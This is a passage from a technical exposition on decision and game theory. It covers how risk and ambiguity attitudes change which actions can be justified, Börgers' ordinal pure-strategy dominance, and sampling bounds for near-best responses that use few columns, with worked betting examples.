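Risk-seeking has the opposite effect. Suppose a bettor feels each loss in the betting game only half as strongly as a gain of the same size. The bet on horse j then yields 1.5qⱼ − 0.5, so Pass is a best response only if no horse has a probability above 1/3. Its domain shrinks to the single support {1, 2, 3}, where Pass is a best response only to the belief (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

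### Uncertainty about the probabilities

Battigalli and colleagues also treat aversion to ambiguity, where a player is unsure which of several probability models is right. Their criterion computes an action's expected payoff under each model, applies an increasing function φ to it, and averages the results using the player's beliefs about the models. A linear φ gives ordinary expected payoffs, and a more concave φ means more aversion to ambiguity. With finitely many models, we can treat each model as a column whose entries are the actions' expected payoffs under that model. Making φ more concave then works the same way as making utility more concave, so every justifiable action remains justifiable.

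This principle fails for the *maxmin* criterion, under which a player judges each action by its lowest expected payoff over the models considered possible. In a counterexample from the same paper, each of the two models is certain of one state:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 |
| h | 2/7 | 6/7 |
| m | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| b | 1 | 0 |

At equal probabilities, h yields 4/7, more than any other action, so it is justifiable, and it remains justifiable under every concave φ. It is never justifiable under maxmin, because m guarantees 1/3 and h only 2/7 if both states are possible, and t or b yields 1, more than h does, if only one state is possible. The maxmin criterion here depends only on the support of the belief, so a support belongs to an action's domain exactly when no other action has a higher minimum payoff on it.

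More aversion to risk or ambiguity makes a person's behaviour less informative to an outside observer. Battigalli and colleagues point out that an observer who knows the person's attitudes can rule out fewer actions as these aversions increase.

### When only the ranking is known

An observer may know which outcomes a player prefers but not how strongly. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, studied what rationality rules out in this case. For a single support S, some utility scale with the given ranking puts S in D(x) if and only if no *pure* row weakly dominates x on S.

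If a pure row weakly dominates x on S, it does so on every utility scale with the same ranking of outcomes, so S is never in D(x). Conversely, if no pure row weakly dominates x on S, then S is in D(x) on some scale with the same ranking. To construct one, give the best outcome a utility of −1, the next −M, the next −M², and so on, with M at least the number of columns n. Choose a belief on S whose probabilities are inversely proportional to the size of x's loss in each column, so that every column of S adds the same amount, called one unit, to x's expected loss. Row x then loses |S| units in total. A rival row with a worse outcome than x in some column of S loses at least M ≥ |S| units in that column. A rival with no worse outcome than x on S ties with x in every column of S, because it does not weakly dominate x there. In either case x does at least as well, so S is in D(x).

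A single scale therefore gives every row its largest possible domain. If M is also large enough to make the scale concave in money, the scale describes an extremely risk-averse player. Weinstein likewise finds that the rationalizable set reaches an upper bound under extreme risk aversion and a lower bound under extreme risk love.

On such a scale, even Broker A has a nonempty domain. With M = 4, the eight payoffs in the betting game, from 1 down to −1, have utilities −1, −4, −16, −64, −256, −1,024, −4,096 and −16,384. If a bettor gives horse 1 a probability of 64/65 and horse 3 a probability of 1/65, the expected utilities are about −32 for Broker A, −64 for Pass, −67 for Broker B and −253 for Bet 1, so Broker A is the best response. Its domain contains only {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}, because Broker B weakly dominates it on {1, 2} and Pass weakly dominates it on {2, 3}.

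Gafarov and Salcedo (2014), in *Ordinal dominance and risk aversion*, state the corresponding result for games, that some payoffs consistent with the players' rankings make the rationalizable strategies exactly those that survive repeated elimination of strategies dominated by pure strategies. Guarino (2023), in *Revealing Sequential Rationality and Forward Induction*, uses a form of dominance named after Börgers for games in which players move in turn. There, a strategy is rational if some utility function and some system of conditional beliefs make it optimal.

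### Near-best responses on few columns

*Playing Large Games using Simple Strategies* (Lipton, Markakis and Mehta, 2003) shows that if each entry of a player's matrix is off by at most ε, a best response in the wrong game is within 2ε of the best payoff in the true one. If this much imprecision is acceptable, a simpler belief may also be enough. A belief may need as many as m − 1 columns to make a strategy an exact best response, but far fewer to make it a near-best response when m is large.

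Let ρ be the largest difference between two payoffs in the same column, and suppose that x is a best response to some belief q. For every ε > 0 and every whole number

k > 2ρ² ln(m − 1)/ε²,

x is within ε of the best payoff against some belief on at most k columns, all of them in the support of q.

To prove this, draw k columns independently from q, and let q′ give each column its share of the draws. A rival's gain over x in any column lies between −ρ and ρ, and its average under q is at most zero. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent draws exceeds its expected value by a given amount. Here it implies that the rival's gain under q′ exceeds ε with probability at most exp(−kε²/(2ρ²)). There are m − 1 rivals, so the probability that any of them gains more than ε is at most (m − 1)exp(−kε²/(2ρ²)). This is below 1 for the k above, so at least one set of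 k draws gives a suitable q′.

With ρ = 1 and ε = 0.1, a game with a million rows needs at most 2,764 columns by the sampling bound, regardless of how many columns it has. With 1,000 rows, the sampling bound is 1,382, so the exact bound of 999 is better. The sampling bound becomes the smaller one at about 1,460 rows.

The method goes back to Althöfer, who proved in 1994 that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, any belief can be replaced by a belief on the order of (ln m)/ε² columns without changing any row's expected payoff by more than ε. *Computing sparse approximations deterministically* (1996) gives an algorithm for finding such a belief.

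The logarithm is necessary. Suppose a bettor can pass or bet 1 at even odds on any group of ten horses in a race of twenty, which makes 184,756 possible bets. If all horses are equally likely to win, every bet breaks even on average and passing is a best response. But if the bettor thinks that at most ten horses can win, one of the bets covers all of them and always gains 1. In general, with n horses (n even) and groups of n/2, passing earns 1 less than the best bet under any belief that at most n/2 horses can win. The number of bets, m − 1, is below 2ⁿ, so n/2 is more than half of log₂(m − 1).

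Lipton and colleagues apply the sampling argument to both players at once. They show that in a two-player game with n pure strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, for every k ≥ 12(ln n)/ε², both players can mix evenly over k pure strategies, with repetitions allowed, so that neither can gain more than ε by deviating. Trying all such pairs of mixtures for the smallest such k takes about n to the power of (ln n)/ε² steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent. This was the first method known to find approximate equilibria in less than exponential time.

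They also prove an exact result for payoff matrices of low rank, and its proof works for domains. If A has rank r, its columns lie in an r-dimensional space. The rows' expected payoffs against q are a weighted average of the columns in the support of q. By Carathéodory's theorem, at most r + 1 of those columns, with new weights, give the same average. Every row's expected payoff is then unchanged, so any nonempty domain contains a mixed strategy that uses at most r + 1 columns.
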